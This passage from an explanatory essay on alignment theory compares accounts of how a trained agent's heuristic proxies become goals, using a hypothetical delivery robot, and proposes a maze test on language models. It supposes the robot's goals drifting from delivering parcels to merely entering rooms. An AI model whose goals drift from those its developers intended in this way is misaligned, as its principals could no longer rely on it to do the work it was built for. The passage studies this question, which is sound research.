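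Ruthenis's *Value Formation* describes in detail how planning could take over from heuristics. An agent begins with many simple heuristics that work fairly well. Training then adds a general ability to search for plans, but can't just point it at the intended goal, because the agent would lose the practical knowledge that exists only in the heuristics. So the heuristics direct the search at first. Later, the agent uses the search to examine them, work out what each seems to be for, and combine these purposes into fewer, more general goals.

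In this account, the agent stops caring about the original proxies once it has combined them. Ruthenis describes a vain man who grew up loving expensive cars and silk pillows and concludes that he values status. He can then exchange the cars and pillows for yachts and champagne without regret. Similarly, the delivery robot might conclude that keys and open doors both got it into rooms, and ignore the key when the door is open. But its new goal would be getting into rooms rather than delivering parcels.

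Ruthenis also expects the order in which an agent combines its goals to affect the result, at least in people, because their continued learning strengthens each new combination. An agent with fixed weights might be able to undo a bad combination and start again from the same tendencies. Shard theorists have questioned whether the tendencies would ever lose control, since the search could remain a tool for satisfying them.

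The four views predict different behaviour from a delivery robot that becomes much better at planning and then finds the laboratory door open:

| View | What becomes of the key's stored worth | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Wentworth and Lorell | It stays tied to the plan it serves | Skips the key and avoids disrupting other work |
| Byrnes | It falls to zero when the robot revises its prices | Skips the key |
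| Shard theory | It can persist as one value among several | May still fetch the key, especially where the situation resembles training |
| Ruthenis | It disappears into a more general goal | Skips the key, but may pursue something other than deliveries |

Wentworth, Lorell and Byrnes describe how a planner could treat its means sensibly, so limited computation does not by itself turn means into ends. They do not show that training produces such planners. The trained networks discussed earlier give mixed evidence. Extra computation corrected the Sokoban network's premature pushes, but Leela's preference for safe moves sometimes overrode its look-ahead.

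To decide between these views, researchers would have to compare similar agents at several levels of planning ability. They could give Arghal and colleagues' maze without a door to increasingly capable language models and count how often each picks up the key after writing that it has no use for it.
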